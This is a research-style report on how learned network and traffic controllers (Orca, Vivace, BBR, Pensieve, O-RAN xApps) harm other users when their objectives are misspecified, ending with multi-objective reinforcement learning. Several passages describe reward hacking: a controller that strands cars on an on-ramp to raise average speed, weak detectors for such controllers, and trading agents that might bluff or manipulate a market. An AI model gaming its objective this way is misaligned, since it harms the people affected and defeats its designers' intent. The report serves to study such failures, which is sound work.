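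| BBRv3 | 0.2 and 1 BDP | Takes most of the link | 2 to 3 times the average Cubic flow |
| BBRv3 | 4 BDP | Closer to an even split at long RTTs | An even higher multiple |

At a ratio of 100, the Cubic users get almost no bandwidth. If that ratio held with one Orca flow and four Cubic flows on a full 100 Mbps link, Orca would get about 96 Mbps and each Cubic flow just under 1 Mbps. An equal share would be 20 Mbps per flow.

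Orca's advantage at 0.2 BDP comes partly from Cubic slowing down every time the small buffer overflows. In the test with several Cubic flows, the buffer holds only about 50 packets, so it overflows often. Orca tolerates losses much better and keeps sending.

The delay term in Orca's reward does little to restrain it here. When this buffer is full, the RTT rises from 30 to 36 milliseconds, which lowers power by only a sixth if throughput stays the same. Orca's reward also ignores small queueing delays, according to Liao and colleagues, so the actual penalty may be even smaller. With a 4 BDP buffer, a full queue raises the RTT to 150 milliseconds and cuts power by 80%. Orca's incentive to slow down therefore depends heavily on the buffer size of a router that someone else runs.

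Orca flows didn't share well with each other either. With the same RTT and a 1 BDP buffer, one of two Orca flows consistently got more than twice the goodput of the other. Two Cubic flows shared the link much more evenly. Liao and colleagues suggest that Orca's neural network suppresses Cubic's reactions to loss, which would normally even out the shares.

Mazilu and colleagues call their explanations of Orca's behaviour plausible, because nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from its neural network. Their tests use long flows that always have more data to send, so the results show how the algorithms divide a link under sustained competition, a stage that a web page that loads in a second may never reach.

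### Why Vivace gives way to Cubic

Vivace's behaviour is easier to explain because it evaluates its utility formula while sending. At 50 Mbps, one more megabit per second adds about 0.61 to the throughput term. If the RTT is rising by more than about 0.7 milliseconds per second, the delay penalty on that extra megabit, at its default weight of 900, exceeds the gain, so slowing down increases Vivace's utility. This holds even if Vivace has no effect on the queue.

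A single Cubic flow easily causes such a rise. It fills the buffer, backs off after a loss, and fills it again. On a link with a large buffer, each fill adds tens of milliseconds of delay. Even 50 milliseconds spread over a minute would be a rise of 0.8 milliseconds per second. Vivace therefore keeps slowing down, and Cubic takes the capacity Vivace frees. This happens whichever flow starts first.

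Vivace's designers expected the delay penalty to matter less when Vivace competed with many Cubic flows. Mazilu and colleagues found that Vivace remained TCP-friendly in that case too, taking no more bandwidth than a standard TCP flow.

Here the objective works as written, and the harm falls on the person who chose Vivace. *On the Future of Congestion Control for the Public Internet* (Brown, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a general problem for algorithms that respond to delay, which lose bandwidth to TCP because TCP treats a full buffer as normal. A designer who wants a delay-sensitive algorithm to compete on the public Internet therefore has a reason to make it more aggressive.

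### Faster feedback and earlier starts

In the experiments above, the competing flows had equal RTTs. Mazilu and colleagues also gave one flow an RTT of 20 milliseconds and varied the other's from 20 to 200 milliseconds. Vivace was unfair at all three buffer sizes whenever the RTTs differed, and the flow with the shorter RTT got most of the bandwidth.

The likely reason is that Vivace measures its utility over intervals of one RTT. A flow with an RTT of 20 milliseconds gets ten measurements in the time that a 200-millisecond flow gets one, so it can take up free capacity before the slower flow has finished one trial. Both flows maximise the same utility function, so the difference comes from how often they can act on it. Astraea, which updates at fixed intervals whatever the RTT, came close to equal shares in the same test.

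Cubic also favours flows with shorter RTTs, especially when the buffer is small. BBRv3 can favour flows with longer RTTs instead. With a 1 BDP buffer, the flow with the longer RTT kept more data in the network and starved the other flow.

A similar problem arises when a flow crosses several congested links. Mazilu and colleagues set up three bottlenecks in a row, each with its own short flow, and ran a long flow across all three. With Vivace, the short flows dominated the long one at every buffer size, even though all four flows had the same RTT on an empty network. The long flow waits in three queues, which lengthens its actual RTT and slows its updates, and it also started last.

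Starting last can itself be a disadvantage. In one test, Orca and Cubic shared a link with an RTT of 100 milliseconds and a 1 BDP buffer. Orca dominated if it started first, but the two converged to equal shares if Cubic started first. With a 4 BDP buffer, Orca got no bandwidth if it started second, and its share fluctuated around an equal split if it started first.

Orca relies on the lowest RTT and the highest bandwidth it has observed so far. A flow that starts on an idle link measures both correctly. If Cubic has already filled the link, a new flow never observes the full bandwidth, and the RTT it measures already includes queueing delay. According to Mazilu and colleagues, this makes Orca less aggressive. The flows have the same reward and trained network in both cases and differ only in what they have measured.

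Two BBRv3 flows also shared a link very unevenly when the buffer was 4 BDP, because the second flow sometimes left its start-up phase too early. This happened when the second flow started just after the first had briefly paused to measure the empty link's RTT. The second flow could get little bandwidth at that moment and then treated that amount as the link's capacity.

### BBR as a comparison

Engineers at Google designed BBR by hand, so it shows which of these side effects can occur without learning. It has affected far more people than Aurora or Orca. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that BBR carries about 40% of Internet traffic by volume.

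BBR estimates the bottleneck's bandwidth and the path's round-trip time when the queue is empty, and uses these estimates to decide how much data to keep in the network. The first version, BBRv1, largely ignored packet loss. Brown and colleagues report that several research groups saw one BBR flow take 35 to 40% of a link while competing with as many as 16 Cubic flows. With 16 Cubic flows, an equal share would have been about 6%.

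The cause is a cap on unacknowledged data, which BBRv1 sets at about twice its estimate of the BDP. When BBRv1 competes with Cubic, it pushes Cubic out until it reaches this cap. Nothing in the cap depends on the number of Cubic flows. Ware and colleagues derived a formula for the Cubic flows' combined share of the link:

p = 1/2 − 1/(2X) − 4N/q

where X is the buffer size in BDP, N is the number of BBR flows, and q is the buffer size in packets. BBR gets the remaining 1 − p, minus a correction for the time it spends measuring the RTT. On a 10 Mbps link with an RTT of 40 milliseconds, one BBR flow would get about 81% with a buffer of 2 BDP and 54% with a buffer of 16, before the correction. The formula gives the same share whether BBR faces one Cubic flow or 16.

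Sarpkaya and colleagues tested this with buffers from 1 to 64 BDP. The formula closely matched the measured shares when BBRv1 competed with a single Cubic or Reno flow. BBRv1 took more than an equal share of the link when buffers were small and less when they were large.

BBR also produces part of the effect that Jay and colleagues worried a learning agent might discover. In *An Evaluation of BBR and its variants* (2019), two BBR flows shared a link with two Cubic flows. BBR caused a lot of packet loss, and the Cubic flows lost much of their throughput because they slowed down in response. BBR's designers didn't intend to harm Cubic, but whenever the buffer is small enough to overflow often, a sender that tolerates loss will reduce the throughput of one that backs off.

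Google's engineers tried to fix this in BBRv2 by making it respond to loss. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that BBRv2 got less than an equal share against a single Cubic flow, with both small and large buffers. Cubic keeps filling the buffer until packets are lost. BBRv2 responds by lowering its limit on unacknowledged data, and the limit then stays low. BBRv3 changed the rules again, and in the Sussex tests it took two to three times as much bandwidth as the average Cubic flow with buffers of 0.2 and 1 BDP.

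Brown and colleagues attribute this to a fundamental trade-off rather than careless design. They cite a proof, for a simple model of algorithms that respond to loss, that beyond a certain level no algorithm can be TCP-friendly while also using a link's full capacity and speeding up quickly. A similar result holds for tolerating random loss. The designers of BBR, PCC and Aurora all wanted to replace Cubic because it lacked these performance properties. A learning algorithm that achieves them well can therefore be expected to hurt Cubic, much as a good engineer's rules would.

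### Objective, training or missing information?

Rewriting the objective helps only if the objective is causing the problem. One way to find out is to keep the objective fixed and change something else.

Liao and colleagues started three Vivace flows 40 seconds apart on a link with an RTT of 120 milliseconds, and the flows had barely reached equal rates by the time they ended. With larger steps between trial rates, the flows converged quickly. But on a link with an RTT of 12 milliseconds, the larger steps made the rates so unstable that the flows hardly converged. The utility function determined the equilibrium rates and was the same throughout, but whether the flows reached those rates depended on the step size.

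The range of conditions a controller trains on can matter as much as its reward. Mazilu and colleagues found that Astraea, whose reward includes fairness, shared a link evenly at the RTTs it had trained on, up to 140 ms, but less evenly when both flows had RTTs of 160 to 200 ms.

Orca also did badly when Mazilu and colleagues ran it alone on a link whose capacity and RTT changed every ten seconds. When the link's base RTT jumped, Orca's sending rate collapsed, and when capacity increased, Orca sometimes failed to use it. They attribute this to its reliance on old measurements of the lowest RTT and highest bandwidth, and note that its training had included changes in bandwidth but none in RTT. Orca's reward favours high throughput, so this behaviour already scores badly on its own objective, and adding a penalty for harming other flows wouldn't fix it.

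Tessler and colleagues tested whether a better objective would be enough. Their reward for each flow is

−(target − (RTT / RTT when empty) × √rate)²

which is highest when the product of the two terms equals the target. Flows that share a congested link see roughly the same rise in RTT, so they can only all reach the target if their rates are equal. A flow needs no information about the others to compute this reward.

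Tessler and colleagues then trained a controller on this reward with PPO, the general-purpose algorithm that Jay and colleagues used for Aurora. The controller failed to learn, and with 128 flows it used 1% of the link's capacity. They also trained a controller on the same reward with an algorithm they designed for the task. With 128 flows, this controller used 92% of the capacity, and its slowest flow had 95% of the rate of its fastest. With 8,192 flows, however, the slowest had only 29% of the fastest's rate.

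Tessler and colleagues give two main reasons for PPO's failure. When several controllers learn at once, each faces competitors whose behaviour keeps changing. PPO also picks its actions partly at random, which makes it hard for many flows to stabilise together.

Aurora's failure in Tessler and colleagues' simulator can't be attributed to its reward alone, because PPO also failed there with a reward designed to produce equal rates. Aurora's reward does favour taking capacity from others, but Aurora also had no competitors in training and no input that revealed its own rate. Adding competitors in the simulator didn't make Aurora stable.

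## Do the same side effects appear in road traffic, video streaming and radio networks?

On a shared link, the objective, the training and missing measurements can all cause problems at once. The objective's effect is easier to isolate in a simulator, where researchers can train controllers on one score and judge them by another. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed objectives, or proxies, for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained controllers on each proxy and measured how well the controllers did on the true objective it replaced.

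The flaws are of three kinds. A proxy can have the wrong weights, as when a traffic score counts both commute time and acceleration but penalises acceleration too little. It can also measure the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. Or it can have the wrong scope and measure only part of the system. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

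### The blocked on-ramp

In the main traffic experiment, cars from an on-ramp try to merge onto a highway full of simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can while keeping their distance from the car in front. A neural network controls the autonomous cars on the ramp. It receives the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and sets each car's acceleration.

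The true objective is short commutes with little acceleration, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge cars onto the highway, which slows the traffic there slightly. Larger networks learned to stop cars on the ramp and keep them there. The highway cars then didn't have to slow down, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed went up even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

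Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 speed up to 28, and the average speed is 20 × 28/21 = 26.7. Stopping one car of the 21 raises the average if the others speed up by more than 5%.

A stopped car adds zero to the total speed however long it waits, but its commute time keeps growing. Designers of network objectives face the same choice. If a score adds up the throughput of all flows, starving one flow lowers the total only by that flow's share, whereas the log(throughput) in Remy's objective falls without limit as a flow's rate approaches zero.

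The proxy's average includes the cars on the ramp, unlike Aurora's objective, which leaves out TCP users. But the gain on the highway outweighs the ramp cars' loss. Pan and colleagues also tested a proxy with the wrong scope, which measured speeds only near the merge, and training on it lowered the true objective too.

### Five of nine proxies

Pan and colleagues varied the controllers' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Larger networks did worse on the true objective with five of the nine proxies, and the drop was abrupt for four of those five.

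| Error in the proxy | Proxies tested | Lowered the true objective | Did so abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to rank the three errors, and the effect of a wrong weight depends on how wrong it is. The count also depends on what the researchers varied. The table lists one of the Atari proxies as harmless, although it penalises jerky movement too little. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a proxy of this kind, the agent's score on the true objective rose at first and then fell.

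In the insulin case, either health or cost can defensibly be the true objective, because an objective is misspecified only relative to somebody's goal. Pan and colleagues trained the controller to reduce a patient's health risk, and took the cost of treatment as the true objective, from the viewpoint of a patient who struggles to pay. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same simulator but made health the true objective and used a proxy that emphasized saving money.

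Abrupt drops are a practical problem because they are hard to predict from tests on smaller controllers. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad controllers by comparing their actions with those of a small trusted one. For the average-speed proxy, 7 of 23 controllers were bad. Two detectors that averaged the differences over time rated a random bad controller as more suspicious than a random good one only 53% and 55% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. A third, based on the range of the differences, reached 71%.

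### What later work adds

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a controller on average speed in the same traffic simulator, and it blocked the ramp again. They defined the true objective as minus the total commute time of all vehicles. On this measure, a policy that imitated human drivers scored −2,280, a controller trained on the true objective scored −930, and the one trained on average speed scored −57,380. When they still trained the controller on average speed but penalised it for departing from human-like driving, its best score was −1,150.

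They explain that average speed is a good proxy as long as people drive normally. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, as the data from their human-like policy clearly showed. This relation no longer holds when a controller does something human drivers rarely do, like stopping indefinitely on a ramp. An engineer who had checked the proxy against records of ordinary traffic would have found nothing wrong with it. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found a negative correlation for this proxy, but they measured it on their own learned controllers' behaviour.

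Aurora's designers were in a similar position. They tested it with one sender on each link, where a high score went with good service for everyone using the link.

Researchers still use the on-ramp as a test case. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses its environment and average-speed proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train controllers to do well under the worst true objective that is still correlated with the proxy. All of this evidence comes from one simulated junction. Laidlaw and colleagues compared ways of restraining a controller, not networks of different sizes, so the claim about abrupt drops still rests on the 2022 experiments.

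### The three errors on a network link

Aurora's reward has the wrong scope because it leaves out other users of the link. Its weights are also wrong for fast links, where the delay penalty is tiny compared with the throughput reward.

TCP has no written objective, but its rules contain a conceptual error because they treat every lost packet as a sign of congestion. PCC Vivace's delay penalty contains another, since it uses growth in round-trip time as a proxy for the queue.

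A designer can sometimes compensate for an objective's wrong scope by adjusting its weights. Vivace's large delay penalty makes up for the delay that each sender causes others, but it also makes Vivace give up bandwidth to a single Cubic flow.

Adjusting the weights in an objective doesn't help much when the harm a sender causes barely affects its own measurements. With the smallest buffer in the Sussex tests, Orca could starve the Cubic flows while its own delay barely rose, so even a much heavier delay penalty would have had little effect.

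### One viewer's quality of experience

Video streaming services cut each video into chunks of a few seconds and store every chunk at several bitrates. The player on the viewer's device picks a bitrate for each chunk and keeps the downloaded video in a playback buffer. If the buffer empties, the picture freezes while the player waits for data, which engineers call rebuffering.

Pensieve, which Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) presented in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, uses reinforcement learning to pick the bitrates. Its reward is the viewer's quality of experience (QoE). *Generative Flow Networks for Personalized Multimedia Systems* (2025) gives the widely used formula as

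QoE = α · Σ q(Bₙ) − β · Σ Tₙ − γ · Σ |q(Bₙ₊₁) − q(Bₙ)|

where Bₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q(Bₙ) is the quality the viewer perceives at that bitrate, and Tₙ is the time spent rebuffering. The last term penalises jumps in quality between one chunk and the next. According to *Cross-Layer Effects on Training Neural Algorithms for Video Streaming* (2018), the metric used to evaluate Pensieve has these same three parts.

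Everything in the formula and in Pensieve's inputs concerns one viewer. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) lists the inputs as the last bitrate, recent throughput and download times, the playback buffer, the number of chunks left and the available bitrates, which range from 0.3 to 4.3 Mbps.

Pensieve's training also leaves out other viewers. It learns in a simulator that calculates each download time from the size of the chunk and a recording of network throughput. The recorded throughput stays the same however much video Pensieve requests, so its requests can't reduce anyone else's throughput during training. Aurora, by contrast, trained on a link that its own packets could fill. Mao and colleagues report an average QoE 12 to 25% higher than that of the best existing method, in tests that included real networks, but this figure again covers only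 the person using the controller.

The weights also matter to other people, because changing them to suit one viewer's preferences changes when and how heavily that viewer loads the link. When Mao and colleagues changed the metric to favour high-definition video, Pensieve downloaded at 0.3 Mbps to build its buffer and then jumped to 1.85 Mbps for nearly 80 seconds.

### How much can a video player take?

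A video player can affect other traffic on a shared link less than Aurora can, because it chooses only how much data to request. TCP normally controls how fast the data arrives.

Suppose two players share a 6 Mbps link and TCP divides it equally whenever both are downloading. If the first player picks 1.2 Mbps video, it is idle for more than half the time, and the second averages 4.8 Mbps, enough for the top bitrate of 4.3 Mbps. If the first player moves up to 2.85 Mbps, the second averages only 3.15 Mbps and has to drop to 2.85 Mbps as well. Neither player's objective includes the other viewer's loss of quality. But the process stops at an equal split, because if the first player requested 4.3 Mbps, its chunks would arrive too slowly and its own rebuffering penalty would make it return to a lower bitrate.

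A streaming company can get around this limit by opening more connections. *End-to-End Transport for Video QoE Fairness* (Nathan, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Netflix and YouTube typically downloaded video over three parallel TCP connections. If TCP divides a link equally between connections, a viewer with three connections gets 75% of it and a neighbour with one gets 25%. For two users who could each fill the link alone, this is a relative harm of 0.25. Netflix opened more connections when a video was starting and its buffer was low. This didn't require a learning algorithm, but a learned controller that chose the number of connections, with one viewer's QoE as its reward, could increase that reward by opening more.

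Equal throughput doesn't give viewers equal quality either. Nathan and colleagues point out that a video at 1 Mbps looks better on a phone than on a large television, and that some content needs a higher bitrate than other content for the same quality. A formula that measures quality by bitrate is therefore also conceptually wrong. *On the Efficiency and Fairness of Multiplayer HTTP-based Adaptive Video Streaming* (2016) similarly concludes from theory that TCP's way of sharing bandwidth isn't enough to ensure that competing players deliver equal QoE.

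The mix of video players on a shared link can affect how equal their QoE is. *CANE* (2023) reports tests of YouTube's player and two published algorithms, MPC and BOLA, on shared links. MPC picks the bitrates that maximise predicted QoE over the next several chunks. QoE was much less equal when YouTube and MPC players shared a link than when all the players were of the same type. The YouTube viewers did better than the MPC viewers, and better than they would have done against other YouTube players. Mixing MPC with BOLA had no such effect.

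One plausible reason is caution. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a cautious version of MPC estimated the available throughput at about 2 Mbps when the average was 4.5 Mbps. A more aggressive player can use the capacity that a cautious one leaves unused. If so, Pensieve should do well at the expense of cautious players, but the *CANE* comparison concerns other players, so it is only indirect evidence about Pensieve.

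### What changes when the objective covers several viewers

Nathan and colleagues built Minerva, which shifts bandwidth between one provider's viewers. Its objective is to raise the lowest average QoE per chunk among those viewers. Each player calculates a weight from its own video and buffer, and the sending algorithm gives it bandwidth in proportion to that weight. The players don't exchange information.

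A single-viewer objective doesn't account for shifting bandwidth between viewers. A viewer with a minute of video in the buffer can give up bandwidth for a while without noticing, and a viewer who has just pressed play can use it to avoid a freeze. Nathan and colleagues started a second video 70 seconds after the first. With Cubic, the first player kept its large buffer while the second had to lower its quality to avoid freezing. With Minerva, the first player's buffer shrank and the second viewer received higher-quality video.

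Compared with Cubic and BBR, Minerva improved 15 to 32% of the videos by as much as a step from 720p to 1080p. When videos started and stopped at different times, it cut rebuffering time by 47% on average. These figures give a rough idea of how much quality the single-viewer approach wastes, though they depend on Minerva's own measure of quality. Minerva's benefits carried over when it ran over a real home network.

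Minerva's objective still counts only the people watching the provider's videos. Nathan and colleagues protect everyone else by scaling the weights so that a group of Minerva videos takes as much total bandwidth as the same number of Cubic flows. In their tests, the group stayed within 4% of that share.

*Generative Flow Networks for Personalized Multimedia Systems* takes a simpler approach for short video feeds, subtracting a penalty for every chunk downloaded, including those nobody watches. This discourages waste, which may help other users, but the penalty per megabyte is the same on an idle link as on a crowded one. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the amount of data is the wrong concept if the aim is to avoid harming other users.

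### Control applications on a mobile network

A mobile operator's radio access network connects phones to the rest of the network. Under specifications from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, operators can install independent control applications that adjust the radio access network automatically. Some of these, called xApps, act at intervals between 10 milliseconds and 1 second.

*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) considers four xApps. One adjusts the handover of phones between cells to prevent dropped connections, and another adjusts it to spread the load. A third tunes transmit power for coverage and capacity, and a fourth switches off lightly used cells to save energy. Each can improve its own score while making another's worse.

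*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the O-RAN Alliance's three types of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications change the same setting. In an indirect conflict, they change different settings with a visible dependency, as when switching off a radio affects its transmission power. An implicit conflict is harder to detect because one application's settings turn out to affect something that another controls. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) gives the example of an energy application that switches off radio units just as another application needs them for bandwidth-heavy services. Two senders on one link are in a similar position because each sets only its own rate but affects the other through the queue.

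Brach del Prever and colleagues measured a direct conflict between two xApps. One saved energy by reducing the number of resource blocks (the units in which a base station allocates radio capacity), and the other added blocks to raise throughput. The researchers tested them on Colosseum, which runs real network software over emulated radio channels, with one base station and three moving users who together requested only 3.5 Mbps.

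They first ran each application alone and compared the results for the user with the heaviest traffic, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was 0.99 for the blocks allocated but only 0.34 for throughput and 0.13 for data waiting to be sent. The allocations barely overlapped, but the effects on the user differed much less. Brach del Prever and colleagues attribute this to the radio and traffic conditions. The energy application also guaranteed enough blocks to satisfy requests, and a user who requests 2 Mbps gains little from spare capacity, so the results could be quite different in a busy cell.

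They then ran both applications together. Because the latest command stays in force until the next one arrives, the application that sends commands more often has more influence. If application i sends a command every τᵢ seconds, its weight in their forecast is

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σ (1/τⱼ)

When the energy application acts every 2 seconds and the throughput application every 10, the weights are 83% for energy and 17% for throughput. Swapping the timers swaps the weights. The forecasts matched the measured throughput closely, with distances between 0.08 and 0.17. The worst match was for the number of blocks when the energy application acted more often, with a distance of 0.45, partly because of that application's guarantee to users.

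So the balance between energy and throughput depended on two timers, although nobody had decided that saving energy was worth five times as much as throughput. In effect, the pair had an unwritten objective with the wrong weights. Vivace flows with short round-trip times gain an advantage in a similar way, because they act on their utility more often.

One operator installs both xApps, pays for the electricity and answers to its customers for slow service. It therefore bears much of the loss from the conflict and has a reason to fix it. This makes the case more like a greedy controller inside a company's data centre than one on the public Internet.

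The applications in this experiment followed fixed rules that added or removed three units at a time, so the conflict came from their opposing goals and not from learning. It's hard to predict from this how two trained applications would behave. The forecast assumes that each application behaves much the same alongside the other as it does alone, and Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that it may become less accurate if the two react strongly to each other. Trained controllers could well react this way, as the unstable Aurora flows did in the data-centre simulator.

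Other measurements of these conflicts come from simulation. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) simulates an energy application and a coverage application that issue opposite requests for transmit power. Its method decides whether to tolerate a conflict, wait or step in, and it improved energy efficiency by 2.6% compared with never stepping in. It also made 30% fewer unnecessary interventions, so some of these conflicts evidently did not need fixing. There is very little evidence from real phones. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) reviews earlier work that includes two testbed studies with commercial devices, one with a single device and the other with three.

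## Does multi-objective design remove the side effects?

In the test with two xApps, two timers set the balance between saving energy and raising throughput, and nobody had chosen that balance. Multi-objective reinforcement learning makes such choices explicit, because the designer scores each goal separately and somebody then decides how much each one matters. This helps when an objective has the wrong weights, but it protects other users only if their results are among the goals and somebody gives those results a weight.

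### Rewards as lists of numbers

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam whose operators want to generate electricity, supply farmers with water and prevent floods. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer assigns points to each goal, trains a controller, looks at what it does, and adjusts the points until the behaviour is acceptable. In the multi-objective version, the reward is a vector with one number for each goal, so every policy (a rule for choosing actions) has a list of values instead of a single score.

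One policy beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy beats in this way make up the Pareto front. Choosing among them requires a preference function, which turns each policy's scores on the goals into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum.

Hayes and colleagues object to the usual method partly because engineers have to guess the weights before seeing the alternatives, and the results can respond to the weights in unexpected ways. *A Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, by Xia, Chen and colleagues, gives an example. On a mobile connection recorded in a taxi, their congestion controller reached 19.1 Mbps with a delay of 181 milliseconds when the preference for throughput was 0.975. Lowering the preference to 0.96 reduced throughput by 19% and delay by 70%. Many users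 would welcome that trade, but an engineer who had tried only the first setting wouldn't know it was available.

### What a weighted sum can't select

Suppose two users share a radio channel. A controller can give the whole channel to either user, who then gets 10 Mbps, or let both transmit at once, in which case interference wastes a fifth of the capacity and each gets 4 Mbps. The three policies have the values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are on the Pareto front, because switching from any one to another leaves one user with less. Computing the front therefore doesn't rule out policies that give one user nothing.

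If user 1 has a weight of w and user 2 a weight of 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the first two policies always scores 5 or more, and (4, 4) never scores highest. If transmitting together gave each user 6 Mbps, it would score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the general rule that no weighted sum is highest for a policy in a concave part of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards.

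Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the two rates, as Remy's objective does for throughput, selects (4, 4). This policy scores 2 × ln 4 = 2.77, while both policies that set a rate to zero score minus infinity.

The controller could also alternate between the first two policies. Each user would then average 5 Mbps, which is better for both than 4, but one of them would have nothing at any given moment. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on when the logarithms are taken:

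| Policy | Average rates | Sum with equal weights | Logs of the average rates | Average of the logs in each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to user 1 | (10, 0) | 5 | −∞ | −∞ |
| All to user 2 | (0, 10) | 5 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Both at once | (4, 4) | 4 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Alternate | (5, 5) | 5 | 3.22 | −∞ |

Hayes and colleagues explain this difference with a commuter. If her employer is flexible, she can sometimes be late as long as she is usually on time, so the average over many journeys matters. If her employer fines her for every late arrival, each journey matters separately. On a network, two people uploading large files would both finish sooner by alternating minute by minute. The same alternation would freeze a video call for every other minute, but a viewer with two minutes of video buffered wouldn't notice it. The designer therefore has to know whether a temporary loss of service hurts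 users and, if so, after how long.

### Is a single number enough?

Vamplew and colleagues were replying to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had argued that maximising a scalar reward, meaning a single number, is enough to produce intelligence. Silver and colleagues pointed out that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and argued that a general method for maximising a scalar would solve the special cases too.

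Vamplew and colleagues answer that the scalar is the special case, a vector of length one. They add that a controller trained only on a total score has to learn again when priorities change, while one that has learned about each goal separately can switch almost immediately. Separate goals also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. With a single score, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451, but with separate goals it could report that swerving would have saved the vase and raised the risk of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then decide that the robot had been too careful about the dog.

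The limits of weighted sums don't settle the argument, because the sum of logarithms is also a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when a scalar is enough. They start from four conditions on preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern made standard in decision theory:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
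- Transitivity: the comparisons never go round in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a designer's preferences meet all four, each possible history can be given a number so that the expected value of that number ranks all prospects in the designer's order of preference. The reward for each step can then be the change in that number.

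This gives a fairly rich scalar reward. For the two radio users, suppose the number is ln(1 + total for user 1) + ln(1 + total for user 2), with totals in megabits. If user 1 has received 10 megabits and user 2 none, sending another 10 to user 1 gives a reward of 0.65, while sending them to user 2 gives 2.40. A controller would learn to alternate between the users. But the reward depends on how much each user has already received, so computing it requires a record of those totals. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which says that putting the same step before two possible futures may change the strength of the preference between them only by a factor that depends on that step.

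Some reasonable preferences fail the conditions. Suppose a designer is indifferent between giving the channel to user 1 and giving it to user 2, but would rather toss a coin so that both have a chance. This preference breaks independence. Unless the toss itself counts as part of the outcome, a scalar reward can't express it, because the expected score of the toss is the average of two equal scores and so is no higher than either. Taking logarithms of average rates produces this kind of preference. Strict priorities, which Vamplew and colleagues also mention, break continuity. If a designer won't accept even a tiny risk of starving a user for any gain in speed, there is no level of risk at which the designer would be indifferent between taking it and refusing it.

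A scalar can do much more than a weighted sum, though it can't do everything. For the side effects of network controllers, however, the number of rewards matters less than whose results they measure. In an example that Vamplew and colleagues use against scalar rewards, software agents trade home-generated electricity for their households, and each agent's main goal is to keep its household comfortable and its costs low. The best way to raise the reward might be to manipulate the market or submit bluff bids. Scoring comfort and cost separately would leave the incentive to bluff in place, because a successful bluff lowers the household's costs without reducing its comfort. The other households pay for the bluff, and neither score includes their bills.

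Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that "Objectives are not agents." They criticise researchers who treat one agent's goals as if they were rival parties and let them vote or bargain. They add that an altruistic agent can include other agents' results among its own goals, and they describe a weak test of fairness for this case. The test sorts the users' results from lowest to highest and keeps a running total. For the radio users, (10, 0) becomes (0, 10), (4, 4) becomes (4, 8), and (5, 5) becomes (5, 10). One division beats another if its running totals are at least as high throughout and higher somewhere, so (5, 5) beats everything else. If alternating is impossible, though, (5, 5) is unavailable and the test doesn't rank (10, 0) against (4, 4). Somebody still has to decide how much total throughput to give up to serve the starved user.

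### MOCC: one controller for many weights

MOCC (Multi-Objective Congestion Control), which Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) presented in *Multi-Objective Congestion Control* after a first version in 2021, addresses the needs of different applications. Each application gives MOCC three weights that add up to 1. Ma and colleagues used 0.8 for throughput, 0.1 for latency and 0.1 for loss when streaming video, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for a video call. The reward is

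r = w₁ · (throughput / link capacity) + w₂ · (base latency / measured latency) + w₃ · (1 − fraction of packets lost)

and each of the three measurements lies between 0 and 1.

The weights determine the reward during training and are also an input to the neural network that sets the sending rate. A small sub-network processes them and combines them with the same three network measurements that Aurora uses. A single trained network can therefore behave differently for different applications, whereas Aurora needs a separate training run for each set of weights.

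There are infinitely many possible combinations of weights, so Ma and colleagues trained on the 36 in which the three weights are nonzero multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1. They began with three combinations that were far apart. Then they went through the rest repeatedly, moving from each combination to a similar one and training for only a few steps at a time. Similar weights require similar behaviour, so what the network learned for one combination helped it learn the next. This cut the training time from more than six days to 8.4 hours.

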